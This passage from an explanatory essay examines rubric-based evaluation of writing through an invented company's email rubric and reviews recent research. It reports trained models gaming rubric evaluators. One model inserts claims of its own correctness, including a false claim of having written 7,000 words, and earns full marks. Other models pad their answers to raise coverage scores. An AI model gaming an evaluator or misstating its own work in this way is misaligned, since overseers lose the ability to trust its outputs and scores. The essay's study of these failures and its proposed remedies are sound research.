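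The problem also arises without a deliberate bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first had a small model imitate science answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained the small model on rubric scores. By the end of training, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claims about their own correctness or compliance. The evaluator gave full marks to one answer in which the model claimed to have written at least 7,000 words and included the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria."

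When the researchers told the same evaluator to give no credit for such claims and regraded the flagged answers, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. More than half of its original score on these answers had come from describing good answers instead of giving them. A different first stage largely prevented this. The small model wrote its own answers, and the larger one, which had the rubric, guided it word by word. After this model was trained further on rubric scores, the software flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score.

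A second evaluator can show when training has started to do harm. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a cheap evaluator's scores and regularly had a stronger one grade the same answers to difficult medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger evaluator's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined while the cheap one's climbed to 72%. They also tried leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. On science questions, the stronger evaluator's score still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points when about half the criteria were left out each time, compared with 21.5 points under ordinary training.

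#### A better evaluator isn't enough

These failures could all come from the evaluator rather than the rubric. To test the rubric's contribution, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong evaluator that rarely misapplied the criteria (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

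The judges without the rubric also rated the answers on seven-point scales:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model included more of the required facts, but its answers were longer and less accurate. The rubrics help explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might become bloated or misleading.

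Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, offer a remedy that doesn't require a list of faults. They split each answer into units of about one sentence and calculate its precision, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. They combine this with coverage, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In its simplest form, the score is:

score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

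An answer with 90% coverage and 30% precision scores 0.45, while one with 80% coverage and 70% precision scores 0.75, so padding an answer no longer raises its score. In a test on medical questions, a model trained on coverage alone beat the original model only 10.6% of the time. A model trained on a score that included precision beat it 68.0% of the time and gave much shorter answers.

AI models did the judging in all these experiments, and the trained models were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to an office. The direction of the results probably will, particularly if a company lets a model redraft its emails until they pass. The invented company took most of its voice criteria from its editors' rejections, and two of the three forbid something. That is an advantage, because a rubric based on what good emails contain would have been easier to satisfy by adding words.

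### Values and reasons in place of detailed rules

AI developers face a related choice when they decide how to guide a model's behavior. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its published statement of how it intends its models to behave, around five values, including honesty and care. It also retired much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment for situations that instructions don't cover. It kept some firm boundaries, which work much like gates.

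Anthropic's experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) bear on the same choice. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents explaining Anthropic's intentions also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

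Both are about guiding models rather than evaluating work, so neither shows that an evaluator would judge emails better from a statement of values than from a list of criteria. A model can also interpret "care" in its own way, just as it can with "warm but not chummy". Still, both give the invented company a reason to keep the explanations beside its criteria and to test whether the explanations help with kinds of email that the criteria didn't anticipate.

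### What writing the norm down gains

An organization that leaves its norm unwritten also loses things, such as consistency, though these losses are harder to see. Consistency is part of the reason statistical models of judges can outpredict the judges themselves. But it helps only with what the criteria include, so an evaluator that follows a rubric with no criterion for coldness will overlook it every time.

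Written criteria also let people disagree openly. Suppose a writer at the invented company learns that her maintenance email failed because it joked about bad news. She can argue that maintenance at three in the morning isn't bad news, and the editors can change the definition or explain why they won't. If they had only said "not us", she could have tried another joke or given up. Written criteria help norm holders too. The editors in this example had worked together for years without realizing that they disagreed about maintenance.

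Newcomers probably gain the most from written criteria. The chick study shows how much a well-chosen sentence can help a learner. In *Cognitive Task Analysis-Based Training* (2013), a meta-analysis, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon found that training based on structured interviews with experts was on average much more effective than other training. A new editor who receives the rubric and its anchor examples could learn in a week some of what her colleagues learned from a year of corrections. But if she sees nothing else, her judgment will have the same gaps as the rubric, and she will eventually be one of the people expected to notice those gaps.

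### Estimating the gap

The invented company can measure how much its rubric leaves out by comparing the rubric's results with verdicts its editors gave without explanation, since giving reasons can change a verdict. It already has such verdicts for its held-out set of 200 drafts. But the evaluator's score on that set reflects both mistakes in the rubric and mistakes in applying it.

To separate them, the company hires two freelance editors who have never worked there. They apply the rubric by hand, without seeing anyone's verdicts, and settle their differences by rereading the criteria. The company's own staff might fill holes in the rubric from memory, which would make the gap look smaller. The results (all the figures here are invented) are:

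| | Bad drafts caught, of 40 | Good drafts wrongly rejected, of 160 | Total disagreements with the editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator with the rubric** | 30 | 16 | 26 |
| **Freelancers with the rubric** | 33 | 5 | 12 |

The rubric itself therefore accounts for about 12 disagreements, or 6% of the drafts, and a better evaluator might remove most of the other 14. Because most drafts are good, the 6% figure understates how often bad drafts pass. Seven of the 40 bad drafts (about 18%) pass the rubric even when careful people apply it. With only 40 bad drafts, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 32%.

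Some of the 12 disagreements may be the editors' mistakes. When the three editors regrade all 200 drafts blind, their majority verdict changes on only two. If mistakes are random, each round has about one wrong verdict, so inconsistency explains perhaps one of the 12. Other organizations may need a much larger correction, as METR did when its maintainers rejected a third of the code their projects had already accepted.

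In that second grading, the editors again reject six of the seven bad drafts the rubric passed. The rubric writer waits until then to ask which line put them off. Four of the drafts read like server logs. He can write a criterion for that, but he will have to test it on new drafts. The editors can say only that something is off about the other two. Those rejections might depend on a judgment nobody can state, or on a feature as simple as a chick's that nobody has noticed yet. He keeps both drafts as examples and looks for similar ones.

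This estimate applies only to drafts by people who weren't aiming at the rubric. The company therefore has a language model rewrite 40 other failed drafts until the evaluator passes each one. The editors read the rewrites without seeing any scores and reject 15 of the 40 (38%). They had rejected 10 of the 154 ordinary held-out drafts that the evaluator passed (6%). The company decides that the model may rewrite a draft once, without seeing the evaluator's verdict, and that an editor will read every rewritten email before it goes out.
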